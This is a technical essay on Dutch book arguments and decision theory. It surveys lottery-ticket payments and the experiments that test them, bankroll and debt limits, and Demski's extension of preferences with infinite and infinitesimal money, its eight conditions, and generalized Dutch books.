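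According to the proposal, we can derive probabilities from the preferences of anyone with a valid currency, even if the currency comes only in rational amounts. On this proposal, anyone who maximizes expected utility has a valid currency, provided that the available outcomes cover a sufficient variety of utilities. The proposal improves on simply announcing that payoffs are in utility, since we can check the tests against the agent's rankings. But she must be able to rank acts that assign any of these outcomes to any state, which brings back the difficulty with Savage's acts. The third test also assumes what Armendt calls the value-independence of bets, since it requires that holding X make no difference to whether she wants Y.

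### Tickets in a lottery

Cedric Smith, in *Consistency in Statistical Inference and Decision* (1961), proposed paying bets in chances to win one fixed prize. These chances are more tangible than utility, and a bookmaker can use them without first measuring anyone's utility function. Suppose the prize is $50 and each ticket adds one percentage point to the chance of winning it. The zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, so we can set the utility of winning at 1 and of not winning at 0. The expected utility of holding k tickets is then k/100. Each ticket adds the same amount, however sharply the agent's utility for money curves, because she can only end up with $50 or nothing.

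Suppose one contract pays 40 tickets if A is true and another pays 40 tickets if A is false. An agent who believes A to degree one half should now value each contract at exactly 20 tickets, whether she is rich or poor.

Economists often use tickets with a scoring rule, a formula that pays people according to how close their reported probability is to the truth. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, someone who reports a 30% chance of drawing a red ball earns 51 points if the ball is red and 91 if it is white. If the points are dollars, a risk-averse person will move her report towards 50%, where she earns the same either way. With one moderately curved utility function, someone who thinks red is 30% likely does best to report 34%. If each point is instead a one per cent chance of a prize, she does best to report 30%.

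Tickets work only if the agent prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one and treats a chance of a chance as a single combined chance, so that a 50% chance of 40 tickets is as good to her as 20 tickets for certain. The second requirement is more demanding, and it is the kind of assumption about known chances that Demski wanted to avoid. The prize could also be worth more to her if A is true than if A is false, and tickets don't correct for that.

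### What people do when paid in tickets

In *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999) asked people to choose between lotteries and to put values on them. They paid one group in tickets and another directly in money. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality. The difference grew when people had easy access to the lotteries' average payoffs, so trouble with the arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Experimenters largely stopped using tickets after this study.

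Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout revived the method in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (2013), using a much simpler experiment that did not rely on assumptions about strategic play. Their subjects were generally risk averse when playing for money, and tickets moved them significantly towards risk neutrality. In 2014, the same economists published a test of tickets on beliefs, using subjects from the same population and the scoring rule described above. Paying in tickets shifted the reports in the direction expected if it reduced the effect of risk aversion. The economists also estimated the true beliefs of the subjects paid in money by correcting their reports for their attitudes to risk. These estimates matched the average uncorrected reports of the subjects paid in tickets. The match is encouraging, but it depends on the statistical model behind the correction,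 since nobody knew the subjects' true beliefs.

Later tests were less favourable. Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, gave 119 people in Heidelberg two standard tests of risk attitudes, with each ticket worth a one per cent chance of winning €5. In one test they chose among four coin-toss lotteries:

| Tickets if heads | Tickets if tails | Average |
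|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 52 | 28 | 40 |
| 72 | 16 | 44 |
| 84 | 0 | 42 |

The third lottery gave the best chance of the prize, but only 34% picked it. Most chose one of the first two. In the other test, people made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, as the chance of the larger payoff rose from 10% to 100%. Of the 110 people who gave consistent answers, only 19 switched lotteries at the right point, and 11 made the best choices in both tests. Oechssler and Sofianos compared the ten-choice results with those of 947 people who had played for money in the same laboratory, and found no significant difference between the two distributions.

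The incentives were weak, since choosing the safest of the four lotteries over the best one cost only 30 cents on average. Ramsey's worry about trifling stakes may therefore apply to tickets too. In the later journal version, Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021) again found that fewer than half the participants behaved as if risk neutral, and saw at most modest signs that tickets had helped.

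Experimenters usually can't know what people really believe. To get around this, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, and then asked them for that chance. A student who reported a probability q for red had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red, and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. Each version of the experiment had three sessions of ten rounds, with a target of 20 students per session.

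If the stated chance of red is 80%, reporting it honestly gives an overall chance of winning of 84%. Reporting 70% instead lowers this to 83%, so the lie costs 8 cents on average. The lie also looks safer, because it raises the chance of winning on a blue urn from 36% to 51%.

When Danz and colleagues showed students these numbers, many gave false reports, usually too close to 50%, even though the instructions told them that honesty maximized their chance of winning. In a 2020 version of the paper, they put the error rate above 40% and found that only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth. Students who never saw the numbers made far fewer errors and had no systematic bias. In another version of the experiment, students' reports became less accurate as they gradually learned about the incentives from feedback. A calculator for the overall chance of winning removed the bias towards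 50%, but many reports were still false.

The small penalty for lying can't explain this difference by itself, because it was the same for the students who never saw the numbers. Danz and colleagues also removed the question about beliefs and offered people only the pairs of chances. Most still failed to choose the pair that gave the best overall chance of the prize.

These errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When they hid the numbers, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain the gap. This difference in confidence disappeared when they showed the numbers. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) supported the main findings in a replication report. In a wider review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded that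 the incentives in the most popular methods of measuring beliefs discourage honest reports.

A philosopher can reply that a rational agent would treat tickets correctly even if students in Pittsburgh don't. This follows by calculation if the agent maximizes expected utility. But if a Dutch book argument is meant for someone who hasn't yet accepted expected utility, we need a separate reason why she should treat a chance of a chance as a single chance.

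### Debt

Every Dutch book also assumes that the agent can pay what she owes. In the weather example, she took in 80 cents and owed $1 whatever happened. If she has no money of her own, she can hand over only the 80 cents, so she loses nothing.

Demski points out that Dutch book and money pump arguments tend to assume an unlimited bankroll, because otherwise we don't know whether the agent can take part in the trades. A balance of real money can go only a little below zero, because a lender may never recover the debt if the borrower goes bankrupt, dies or disappears. If credit were unlimited, spending would no longer reduce anyone's power to buy things, so people would have no reason to limit their spending. Unlimited debt makes sense only if the agent cares about the balance itself rather than what money can buy.

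Logarithmic utility makes the limit very strict, because the utility of wealth falls without bound as wealth approaches zero. The agent with $100 will never agree to a trade that might leave her with nothing. To sell a contract that pays $1,000 if A is true, she would want at least $909.90, even though she thinks A is only 50% likely.

An opponent can shrink a finite Dutch book until the agent can cover every payment. If her prices shrink in proportion, he still wins, but less, and she may not bother with bets that small. Lottery tickets have limits at both ends, since her chance of the prize can't go below zero or above 100%. Betting in doublings of wealth avoids bankruptcy, but only because each unit lost halves what she has left and so takes fewer dollars than the one before. Losing ten units from $100 still leaves about 10 cents.

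Delay is another problem with real payments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Rowbottom (2007) with observing that a seller receives money when the bet begins and pays out, if at all, only when it ends. The seller can use the buyer's money in the meantime. Someone could therefore reasonably set different prices for buying and selling the same contract, even if every dollar were worth the same to her.

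### Imaginary money

Demski avoids all these problems by making the money imaginary. The amount m can be any size, positive or negative, and nobody has to collect a debt or wait for a payment. We can stipulate that the agent always wants more money and that equal amounts add equal value.

In 2004, David Christensen described what he called simple agents, who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He argued that if incoherent beliefs are defective in a simple agent, they must be defective in everyone, since the beliefs are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the simple agent approves the losing bets only because her beliefs are combined with her unusual desires, so the same beliefs might be harmless in someone who wanted other things.

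Demski keeps the agent's original desires, such as those about walks, films and the weather, and adds a desire for an imaginary quantity that the agent has never encountered. Her original preferences don't determine whether she should want this quantity or how she should trade it against a walk, so everything we learn from her prices depends on the conditions we impose on the quantity.

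## Stating how the added money behaves and checking that the old preferences survive

Because the added money is imaginary, we have to stipulate its properties. Demski states eight conditions in *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* and claims in Lemma 1 that any preferences over propositions can be extended to prospects in a way that satisfies all eight. The lemma is true, so the conditions alone rule out no preferences over propositions. However, its proof needs two repairs, and a Dutch book argument requires more than the lemma establishes.

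The amounts of money come from an ordered field, M. A field is a number system in which we can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. In an ordered field, the numbers are also ranked by size, adding the same number to both sides of a comparison preserves it, and the product of two positive numbers is positive. The rational numbers and the real numbers are ordered fields. The whole numbers are not a field, because 1 divided by 3 is not a whole number.

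### The eight conditions

Ch is the agent's original choice function on propositions, and Ch′ extends it to prospects. A menu S is a non-empty set of prospects, and S + m is S with m added to every option. S₋ₘ is S with m subtracted from only the options in Ch′(S).

1. The agent always chooses something, and only from the menu: Ch′(S) ⊆ S and Ch′(S) ≠ ∅. This takes the place of completeness, as it did for the original choices. An opponent needs it because an agent who could decline to choose would bring the trading to a halt.

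2. Choices that involve no money or contracts stay as they were. If T is a set of propositions and T₀ is the set of prospects (P, 0, ∅) for P in T, then Ch′(T₀) = Ch(T)₀. This is the test of whether an extension is conservative.

3. More money is better, other things being equal: (P, m, c) ≺ (P, n, c) whenever m < n. The agent therefore has a reason to regret a sure loss.

4. Adding the same sum to every option changes nothing: Ch′(S + m) = Ch′(S) + m. Dollars fail this test for the agent with logarithmic utility, whose prices depend on her wealth. The condition lets an opponent rely on the same price after the agent has already paid several fees.

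5. Any charge breaks a tie. If the agent would choose x or y, and we take any positive sum from x alone, she no longer chooses x. For two options, if x ∼ y then x − m ≺ y for every m > 0.

6. A small enough charge overturns no strict preference. For every menu there is some m > 0 for which Ch′(S₋ₘ) = Ch′(S) − m. For two options, if y ≺ x then y ≺ x − m for some positive m. The money pump for transitivity depends on this, because it guarantees a fee small enough for the agent to pay. Schwarz had to assume as much for his penny.

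7. A large enough charge overturns any strict preference. If the agent would not choose everything on the menu, there is some m for which Ch′(S₋ₘ) contains none of the options in Ch′(S) − m. For two options, if y ≺ x then x − m ≺ y for some m. The later proof that links contract prices to outcomes needs sums of money above and below the value of each outcome, and this condition supplies them.

8. The value of a contract does not depend on the money or the other contracts the agent holds. Write d ⊎ {[B, x]} for the collection d with one more copy of [B, x]. Then (A, m, d ⊎ {[B, x]}) ⪯ (A, m + n, d) exactly when (A, m′, d′ ⊎ {[B, x]}) ⪯ (A, m′ + n, d′), for all m′ and d′. This is contract independence. It lets an opponent add up the prices of separate contracts, so it needs a defence of its own, which comes with the pricing of several contracts together.

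The fourth condition originally said Ch′(S) = Ch′(S + m), which would have required the agent to choose the same options from two menus that may have no options in common. Demski corrected it after a reader of the post caught the error.

The condition on contract independence uses the same A in both comparisons, so it allows what A is to affect how much a contract is worth. Someone who takes it as given that the sky is black should pay more for a contract on rain than someone who doesn't.

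The tie-breaking condition gives each contract at most one price. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the contract [rain, $1] and 40 cents. If we take a cent from the money, she prefers the contract to the remaining 39 cents. If we take a cent from the contract's side instead, she prefers the 40 cents. Adding a cent to both sides then shows that she prefers 41 cents to the contract. The same argument works for any other sum, and it doesn't assume that her preferences are transitive.

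Demski is uneasy about the length of this list. He had to edit his assumptions to make the later arguments work, and he wonders whether slightly different definitions would have led to a different decision theory. He doesn't think conditions on imaginary objects could be false, but we can still check whether every agent could meet them without changing her original preferences.

### Putting the original preference between two kinds of money

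Suppose the agent prefers A to B, and we want to combine this preference with amounts of money. One simple rule is to compare the money first and use her original preference only to break ties. She would then give up A for B plus any sum, however small, so even the smallest charge for A would override her preference. Another is to apply her original preference first and compare the money only if she is indifferent. She would then refuse to give up A for B plus any sum, however large, and would pay any charge to get A instead of B.

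Both rules are lexicographic, meaning they rank options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. *When No Price Is Right* (2022) mentions uses of such orderings, including models of ecological preferences, in which some options are in effect infinitely more valuable than others.

Demski combines the two rules by using money of different orders of magnitude. He uses ε for an infinitesimal amount, greater than zero but smaller than every positive rational number. Its inverse, 1/ε, is larger than every rational number. An amount of money is a sum such as 3/ε + 20 − 5ε, which has an infinite part (3/ε), a finite part (20) and an infinitesimal part (−5ε). For positive rational a and b, aεⁿ is smaller than bεⁿ⁻¹, so a millionth of 1/ε is worth more than a trillion dollars.

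The agent chooses from a menu in three steps:

- She keeps only the options with the largest infinite part of money.
- She applies her original choice function to the propositions in the options that remain, and keeps the options whose propositions it selects.
- From these, she takes the options with the most money, now counting the finite and infinitesimal parts.

With A preferred to B and no contracts, the rule gives these results:

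| First option | Second option | What decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | original preference | A |
| A | B + $1,000 | original preference | A |
| A − $1,000,000 | B + $1,000,000 | original preference | A |
| A | B + 1/ε | infinite part | B + 1/ε |
| A + 1/ε | B + 1/ε + $1,000 | original preference | A + 1/ε |
| B + $5 | B + $5 + ε | remaining money | B + $5 + ε |

Neither A nor B plus $1,000 includes any infinite money, so the agent decides at the second step, by its original preference, and chooses A. It chooses B plus 1/ε over A at the first step, before its original preference matters.

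The construction relies mainly on infinite amounts of money. A charge of $1, or even a million dollars, is already too small to overturn the preference for A over B, so infinitesimal amounts are included mainly because a field that contains 1/ε must also contain its inverse.

Under this rule, A has no exact price in terms of B. B plus any finite sum is worse than A, and B plus any positive infinite sum is better. There is no largest finite sum and no smallest positive infinite one, so no amount added to B makes the agent indifferent between the two.

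### Checking the conditions

The agent always chooses something from a finite menu, because each step leaves at least one option. Some option has the largest infinite part, the original choice function always selects at least one proposition, and one of the options left has the most remaining money. If no option includes any money, the first and third steps remove nothing and the original choice function alone decides, so the extension is conservative.

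Two options with the same proposition can differ only in their money and contracts. The rule doesn't depend on contracts, so the option with more money ranks higher. Adding the same sum to every option shifts their infinite parts equally and their remaining parts equally, so the choice stays the same.

If the agent is willing to choose either x or y, both options come with the same amount of money. An infinite charge on x removes it at the first step. A smaller charge leaves x in at the first step, but x then loses to y at the third step unless the second step has already removed it.

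To find a charge that leaves the choice unchanged, we look at the options that reach the third step. If some are rejected there, any charge smaller than the gap between the winners and the runner-up works. If none are, a penny works. To find a charge that changes the choice, we pick any rejected option and charge the winners enough infinite money to put them below it.

Contract independence holds because the agent ignores contracts. She prefers n to a contract exactly when n is positive, whatever else she holds.

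### An agent with cyclic preferences

This check uses only the fact that the agent always chooses something from a menu, so the original preferences need not be transitive.

Consider the agent who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who takes A when all three are available. The extension keeps all these choices. It also makes her prefer A to B plus $1,000, B to C plus $1,000, and C to A plus $1,000, so her preferences remain cyclic after we add money.

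In Schwarz's money pump, an agent like this lost three pence, but under this extension an opponent can charge her far more. She starts with C and pays $1,000 to swap it for B, $1,000 to swap B for A, and $1,000 to swap A for C. She then has C again and is $3,000 poorer. The opponent could have charged a million dollars for each swap, because no finite fee outweighs any of her original preferences.

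So the conditions on money don't exclude this agent before the money pump catches her, as Demski wanted.

The same goes for an agent whose preference between two options depends on what else is available. She might choose A from a menu of A and B, but B from a menu of A, B and C. The three steps preserve both choices because they apply her original choice function to whichever propositions remain.

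### Two repairs to the proof

Demski describes amounts of money as polynomials in ε with rational coefficients, allowing negative as well as positive powers. We can add, subtract and multiply these amounts, but we can't always divide by them, so they don't form a field.

For example, 1 + ε has no inverse of this form. Suppose we multiply it by some polynomial p whose lowest power of ε is j and whose highest is k. The product includes a term in εʲ, from multiplying p's lowest term by 1, and a term in εᵏ⁺¹, from multiplying p's highest term by ε. Nothing cancels either term, so the product has at least two terms and can't equal 1.

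The eight conditions only add, subtract and compare sums of money, so the missing inverses don't affect them. The missing inverses cause a problem later, in the proof that relies on fractional copies of contracts. To get from a contract that pays 1 + ε to one that pays 1, Demski needs 1/(1 + ε) copies, and his number system doesn't contain that number.

We can fix this by using rational functions, which are fractions of polynomials with a non-zero denominator, because they do form a field. To order them, we treat ε as infinitesimal, so a polynomial has the same sign as the coefficient of its lowest power of ε. A fraction is positive if its numerator and denominator have the same sign.

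The three steps still make sense, because every rational function splits in exactly one way into a sum of negative powers of ε and a remainder that isn't infinite. For instance,

1/(ε + ε²) = 1/ε − 1/(1 + ε).

The infinite part is 1/ε, and the remainder is slightly more than −1. When we add two amounts, we add their infinite parts and their remainders separately. We need nothing more to check the eight conditions.

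The other repair concerns the size of menus. The post states the conditions for every non-empty set of prospects, including infinite ones. If the options are $1, $2, $3, and so on without end, none is best, so the three steps select nothing and the agent fails the requirement to choose something.

Changing how the agent chooses would not satisfactorily rescue the conditions. If the menu contains every whole-dollar sum, negative as well as positive, adding $1 to every option gives the same menu. The condition on adding equal sums then implies that if the agent would choose one sum, she would also choose the sums one dollar higher and one dollar lower. Since she must choose something, she must be willing to choose any sum on the menu, including a loss of a million dollars.

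Requiring that a menu have a best option isn't enough, because any charge for that option, however small, might change the agent's choice. Suppose she can have $1, or any of the sums 1 − ε, 1 − ε², 1 − ε³, and so on. She takes the dollar. But for any positive charge, some power of ε is smaller, so the dollar minus the charge is worth less than one of the other sums.

Restricting the lemma to finite menus removes all these cases. We could relax this slightly and allow infinitely many propositions on a menu, as long as they come with only finitely many different sums of money. The original choices from infinite sets of propositions would then survive too, because those prospects all come with no money. Finite menus are enough for the trading, where the opponent usually offers the agent one alternative to what she already has.

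### What the lemma leaves open

The construction gives every contract a price of zero. Two prospects that differ only in their contracts are equally good, so a contract that pays $1 if it rains is worth nothing to the agent. The contract [⊤, $1], which pays a dollar whatever happens, is also worth nothing.

An opponent can exploit this. If the agent holds [⊤, $1], he offers her a cent for it. She accepts, because she prefers a cent to something she considers worthless, and she loses 99 cents for certain. This would happen even if there were nothing wrong with her original preferences.

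Lemma 1 therefore shows that the conditions on money and contracts don't rule out any original preferences. It doesn't show that any of these preferences has a coherent extension, meaning one that nobody can make a generalized Dutch book against. Whether a coherent extension exists depends on the original preferences, and to find out we have to connect contract prices to the value of outcomes.

The lemma also does little to support contract independence. The construction satisfies that condition because any sum of zeros is zero. An agent who gives contracts sensible prices has to satisfy it some other way.

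Demski doesn't suggest that a real agent would reason according to the construction. He says most agents people usually consider would be better represented with real-valued money and a real number for the value of each proposition. The lemma only requires one extension, however odd, for each set of original preferences.

### Whether ordinary money would have been enough

Demski used infinite money because he thought ordinary money would restrict the agent's original preferences. He says, without proof, that the lemma would fail if M had to be the real numbers.

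That isn't true of the eight conditions as they stand, at least for finite menus. The following rule satisfies them with real money. Each option's score is its money, plus one dollar if its proposition is among those the agent would originally have chosen from the set of propositions on the menu. The agent picks the options with the highest score.

Without money, only the bonus matters, so the agent makes her original choices. Adding the same sum to every option doesn't change which ones score highest. Taking a penny from one of two tied options makes it lose to the other. If some options score lower than the winners, charging every winner the same amount changes nothing when the charge is smaller than the gap to the next-highest score, and overturns the choice when it is larger. These charges don't change which propositions are on the menu, so the bonuses don't change either. Contracts are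 again worth nothing.

This works for every choice function, including those with cyclic preferences or choices that depend on the menu, even when amounts of money are restricted to rational numbers. Lemma 1 wouldn't need ε if its only purpose were to show that the eight conditions don't restrict any agent.

However, the one-dollar rule can turn transitive preferences into cyclic ones. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. Under the rule, she prefers A to B plus 90 cents, because A's bonus is worth a dollar. She prefers B plus 90 cents to C plus $1.80, by a score of $1.90 to $1.80. But she also prefers C plus $1.80 to A, by $1.80 to $1. An opponent can now use this cycle to take money from her, even though her original preferences were transitive and the extension alone created the cycle.

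Demski's construction avoids this problem. If the original preferences are complete and transitive, we can rank prospects by the infinite part of their money, break ties by their propositions, and break any remaining ties by the rest of their money. This ranking is transitive because each of the three comparisons is transitive and any two prospects can be compared at each step.

So a better question is whether every transitive ordering has a transitive extension with real money. Here the answer is no.

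Suppose an agent cares about how long she walks, which can be any length of time between one and two hours, and whether she has tea afterwards. She always prefers a longer walk, however small the difference. If two walks are equally long, she prefers the one followed by tea. Orderings of this kind are a standard example in economics of preferences that no real-valued utility function can represent.

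At each length, the agent must be willing to pay some positive sum for the tea. We can put the lengths where she would pay at least $1 in a first group, those where she would pay at least half a dollar in a second, those where she would pay at least a third of a dollar in a third, and so on. Every length belongs to at least one group, since every positive real number is larger than 1/n for some n.

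If every group contained only finitely many lengths, we could list all the lengths between one hour and two by going through the groups in order. Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain all the real numbers in an interval, so at least one group must contain infinitely many lengths. Suppose, for example, that it is the group where she would pay at least a cent.

We can pick 100,000 lengths from this group and arrange them from shortest to longest. Adding tea at any of these lengths is worth at least a cent, and moving from there to the next length without tea is a further improvement. These gains accumulate, because the extension is transitive and adding equal sums to two options doesn't change the preference between them. The longest of these walks with tea is therefore worth more than the shortest without tea plus $1,000. With ten billion lengths, the difference would be more than $100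 million. Since we never run out of lengths, no real sum could make up for the difference between the shortest walk and the longest one, which violates the condition that a large enough charge overturns any preference.

With infinite money, the agent can pay a dollar for tea at every length without contradiction, because any finite number of dollars adds up to less than 1/ε. The proof relies on the Archimedean property of the real numbers, that enough copies of any positive amount add up to more than any other amount. Demski's amounts lack this property, so the proof fails for them.

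The problem doesn't arise for an agent with only finitely many propositions. If her preferences are complete and transitive, we can assign $0 to the worst propositions, $1 to the next worst, $2 to the next, and so on, giving tied propositions the same value. If we then rank prospects by this value plus their money, the ranking is transitive and satisfies all eight conditions.

Real money is also enough if the agent's propositions form an infinite list. We take them one at a time and give each a rational number between 0 and 1 that ranks it correctly among those already numbered. There is always room because between any two rational numbers there is another. On any finite menu, the gaps between different values are positive, so a small enough charge reverses no strict preference. A charge of more than a dollar reverses any preference between propositions without money.

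This covers any agent who ranks only what she could express in sentences of a language with a finite alphabet, since we can list all such sentences from shortest to longest. It doesn't cover the agent with the walks, because she has preferences about every exact duration between one and two hours, including durations that no sentence could specify.

For a finite algebra, requiring the extension to be coherent doesn't make infinite money necessary again either. By Demski's later theorems, a coherent extension exists only if certain values and probabilities satisfy finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Alfred Tarski's work on the real numbers implies that if a system like this has a solution in any ordered field, it has one in the real numbers.

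## Reading prices off the extended preferences and making the first books

Demski's eight conditions allow the agent to price a contract at almost anything and to have cyclic preferences. To rule out bad prices and cycles, he has her play an imaginary game against a bookmaker and asks whether she would regret the outcome.

### The game

The bookmaker gives the agent a starting prospect, such as (walk, 0, ∅). He can then offer her any menu of prospects that includes the one she is holding. She picks one according to her extended choice function and holds it until he makes another offer. If that function allows several prospects, the bookmaker chooses among them. Demski doesn't let her pick at random because he wouldn't call an agent safe if she escaped a loss only by luck.

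After the last offer, the bookmaker can test propositions. Suppose the agent holds (walk, 0, {[rain, $1]}) and he tests for rain. If it rains, she has (walk and rain, $1, ∅), and if it stays dry, she has (walk and no rain, 0, ∅). No test can lead to ⊥, so some tests have only one possible result. The bookmaker can stop at any point.

Demski's rules remove a contract when it pays out but keep one that can no longer pay. The example differs by also removing the rain contract on a dry day, because his proofs work only if a contract that can no longer pay is worthless.

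### Regret

The agent regrets a game if she would have done at least as well by keeping the starting prospect, and strictly regrets it if she would have done better. To decide what would have happened, we need to know whether her trades changed the proposition she holds.

To find what the agent would have had without trading, we apply the same tests, with the same results, to her starting prospect. Suppose she starts with (walk, 0, ∅) and pays $10 for the contract [rain, $1]. It rains, so she ends up with (walk and rain, −$9, ∅). Without the trade, it would still have rained and she would have had (walk and rain, 0, ∅). She strictly regrets the game because she prefers more money.

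If her trades did change the proposition, the tests might have come out differently without them. Suppose she swaps (walk, 0, ∅) for (walk and no rain, −$1, ∅), and the bookmaker then tests for rain, which can only come out false. We can't say that she could have had a dry walk for free, because the day is dry only as a result of the trade. Demski therefore counts this as regret only if her result is no better than anything the starting prospect could have become. A dry walk minus a dollar is no better than a free dry walk, but it would also have to be no better than a free wet walk, which is unlikely for someone who was willing to pay for dry weather.

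Demski thinks it would be more natural to compare the agent with agents who have different preferences. But a bookmaker could then promise $100 to anyone with some foolish preference, and every sensible agent would regret not having that preference.

A bookmaker's strategy is a generalized Dutch book if the agent regrets every way the game could go and strictly regrets at least one of them.

### Books against inconsistent choices

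Suppose an agent prefers a walk to a film when those are the only options, but takes the film when a concert is also available. The bookmaker gives her the walk, then lets her swap it for the film or the concert, and she takes the film. He then withdraws the concert and offers to swap the film back for the walk for a cent. If a cent is too much, the condition on small charges guarantees that she will pay some smaller sum. She ends up with the walk she started with and less money.

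Ties need more care. Suppose the agent is indifferent between tea and coffee, but takes only the coffee if water is also on the menu. In Demski's proof, the bookmaker starts her with tea, lets her switch to coffee, and charges her to switch back. This doesn't work, because she is indifferent between the two and would keep the coffee rather than pay to switch.

We can repair the proof by charging her earlier. When all three drinks are on the menu, she strictly rejects the tea, so she would pay some small sum, say a cent, and still take the coffee. The bookmaker then offers tea minus a cent in exchange for her coffee minus a cent. She is still indifferent, so he can make her switch, and she ends up with her original tea and a cent less.

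An agent who is safe from both books always picks exactly those options on the menu that are at least as good as each of the others in a pairwise comparison. Her pairwise preferences therefore determine all her choices.

Demski's book for transitivity also charges only once. Suppose the agent is indifferent between tea and coffee, and between coffee and water, but prefers tea to water. The bookmaker moves her from tea to coffee and from coffee to water for free, then charges her a cent to return to tea. Schwarz's money pump wouldn't work on her because it charges a fee at every step, and she would refuse to pay for either of the first two swaps.

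The book depends on the rule that a menu has to include only what she is holding. Demski contrasts this with John Quiggin's regret theory, in which every earlier offer stays available. Under Quiggin's rule, the free tea would still be on the menu at the last step, and she would have no reason to pay a cent for it.

### Prices below zero and prices for certainties

Demski defines the agent's probability for A as her price for the contract [A, $1], starting from (⊤, 0, ∅). Since her preferences are now transitive, if she prefers the contract to some sum of money, she also prefers it to any smaller sum, and if she prefers some sum to the contract, she also prefers any larger sum to it.

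If no sum is exactly as good as the contract, Demski uses a surreal number as its price. John Conway constructed the surreal numbers by repeatedly placing new numbers between sets of existing ones. The number Demski gets depends partly on the arbitrary order in which he assigns values to prospects. But the books below don't need an exact price. For example, we can say that a contract has a negative price if we know only that the agent would rather have nothing than the contract.

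Suppose she prices [rain, $1] at −20 cents. The bookmaker gives her the contract at the start and offers to take it back for a fee of 10 cents. She agrees, and he tests for rain.

| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| With the trade | −10¢ | −10¢ |
| If she had kept the contract | +100¢ | 0 |
| Difference | −110¢ | −10¢ |

The second column shows why a contract that can no longer pay must disappear or be worthless. An agent might hate holding one enough to pay 10 cents to avoid it. She would then have no regrets on a dry day, and the bookmaker would have no book against her. None of the eight conditions excludes this attitude. Even contract independence lets a contract's price change when she learns that the day is dry.

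Suppose she prices [⊤, $1], which is certain to pay a dollar, at 90 cents. The bookmaker starts her with the contract and buys it for 95 cents. When he tests ⊤, she has 95 cents instead of the dollar the contract would have paid her. If her price is $1.10, he starts her with $1.05 and sells her the contract for all of it, so she ends up with $1. Either way she is certain to lose 5 cents, and only a price of exactly $1 avoids a sure loss.

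A similar book works if she prices the rain contract at $1.10. He again sells it to her for $1.05, and she loses 5 cents if it rains and $1.05 if it doesn't. Ruling out books with a single contract is therefore enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1.

### Zero prices for things that could happen

Demski also requires the agent to put a positive price on every contract that could pay. Suppose she prices [edge, $1] at zero, where "edge" means a tossed coin lands on its edge. The bookmaker starts her with this contract and offers to take it back for nothing. She is indifferent, so he can make her give it up. If the coin lands on its edge, she is a dollar worse off than if she had kept the contract. Otherwise she is equally well off. She weakly regrets the trade in both cases and strictly regrets it in one, so Demski counts this as a generalized Dutch book.

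This book shows a weaker fault than the others, which leave her worse off whatever happens. She can lose but can't gain, and she may well consider the loss practically impossible. The bookmaker can't charge her even a cent, because she would then keep the contract. The book relies entirely on his right to decide when she is indifferent. Someone who thinks that only sure losses show irrationality can reject this book and accept all the others.

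Philosophers use "regularity" for the requirement that every possible proposition have a positive probability. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), a blog post, describes the argument for it as an "almost-Dutch Book" and adds a case in which none of the agent's prices is zero. Suppose she prices a £10 contract on rain and a £10 contract on "rain and heat" at £5 each. She sells the first and buys the second. If the day is hot and rainy, the payments cancel, and if it is dry, neither contract pays. If it rains but isn't hot, she loses £10. Her prices imply a price of zero for a contract on rain without heat, although she has never priced one. The post proves that some set of bets like this exists whenever no probability function that satisfies regularity matches her prices.

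The idea goes back to two papers from 1955. According to *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), Abner Shimony called the requirement "coherence", Kemeny called it "strict fairness", and later writers called it "strict coherence". *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events* explains that it requires every possible loss to come with a possible gain. Shimony and Kemeny showed that prices on a Boolean algebra meet it exactly when they obey the probability axioms and are positive for every proposition that could be true.

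We can easily give every proposition a positive price when there are finitely many, but not for the agent who cares about the exact length of her walk. She has a separate proposition for every length between one and two hours, and only one of them can be true. Assuming the prices of exclusive propositions add up, at most one length can have a price above half a dollar, at most two above a third of a dollar, at most three above a quarter, and so on. If every price were a positive real number, each length would eventually appear in this sequence, and we could list them all. Cantor proved that no such list exists, so some of the prices must be zero or not real numbers.

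Demski's requirement excludes zero, which leaves prices that are positive but infinitesimal. If the agent prefers a contract to nothing, the condition on small charges implies that she would pay some positive sum for it. If money is measured in real numbers, that sum must be a positive real number, which is impossible for some of the lengths. So, whatever her original preferences are, they have no coherent extension to money measured in real numbers.

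In ordinary probability theory, each exact length has a probability of zero if all lengths are equally likely. Demski's agent can't assign these zeros, even though the only risk would be that she gives away contracts she is sure won't pay.

### Starting from beliefs

Demski follows de Finetti in defining probability as a price. Many philosophers start instead with degrees of belief and argue that these determine which prices are rational. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, calls this link Ramsey's Thesis. It applies to someone who is risk neutral and values every pound equally. Suppose she believes A to degree 0.6 and is offered [A, £100], a bet that pays £100 if A is true and nothing otherwise. She must buy it at any price below £60 and refuse it at any price above £60. At exactly £60 she may do either.

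Such an argument also needs the Dutch book theorem and the premise that beliefs are irrational if they require choices that are certain to leave the agent worse off than refusing every bet would.

The two approaches treat negative numbers differently. Prices can be negative, since people pay to get rid of things, so we need a Dutch book to show that a negative price is a mistake for a contract that can only pay out. Pettigrew doesn't think a Dutch book can show the same for beliefs. In his view, 0 just stands for the weakest belief anyone can have, so there is no need to argue against negative degrees of belief.

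Deriving a price from a belief also requires that buying the bet not change the belief. In an example from Schwarz, A is the proposition that the agent won't buy any bets today, so buying a contract on A makes A false. She shouldn't pay anything for the contract, even if she was almost sure of A beforehand.

### The expected utility objection

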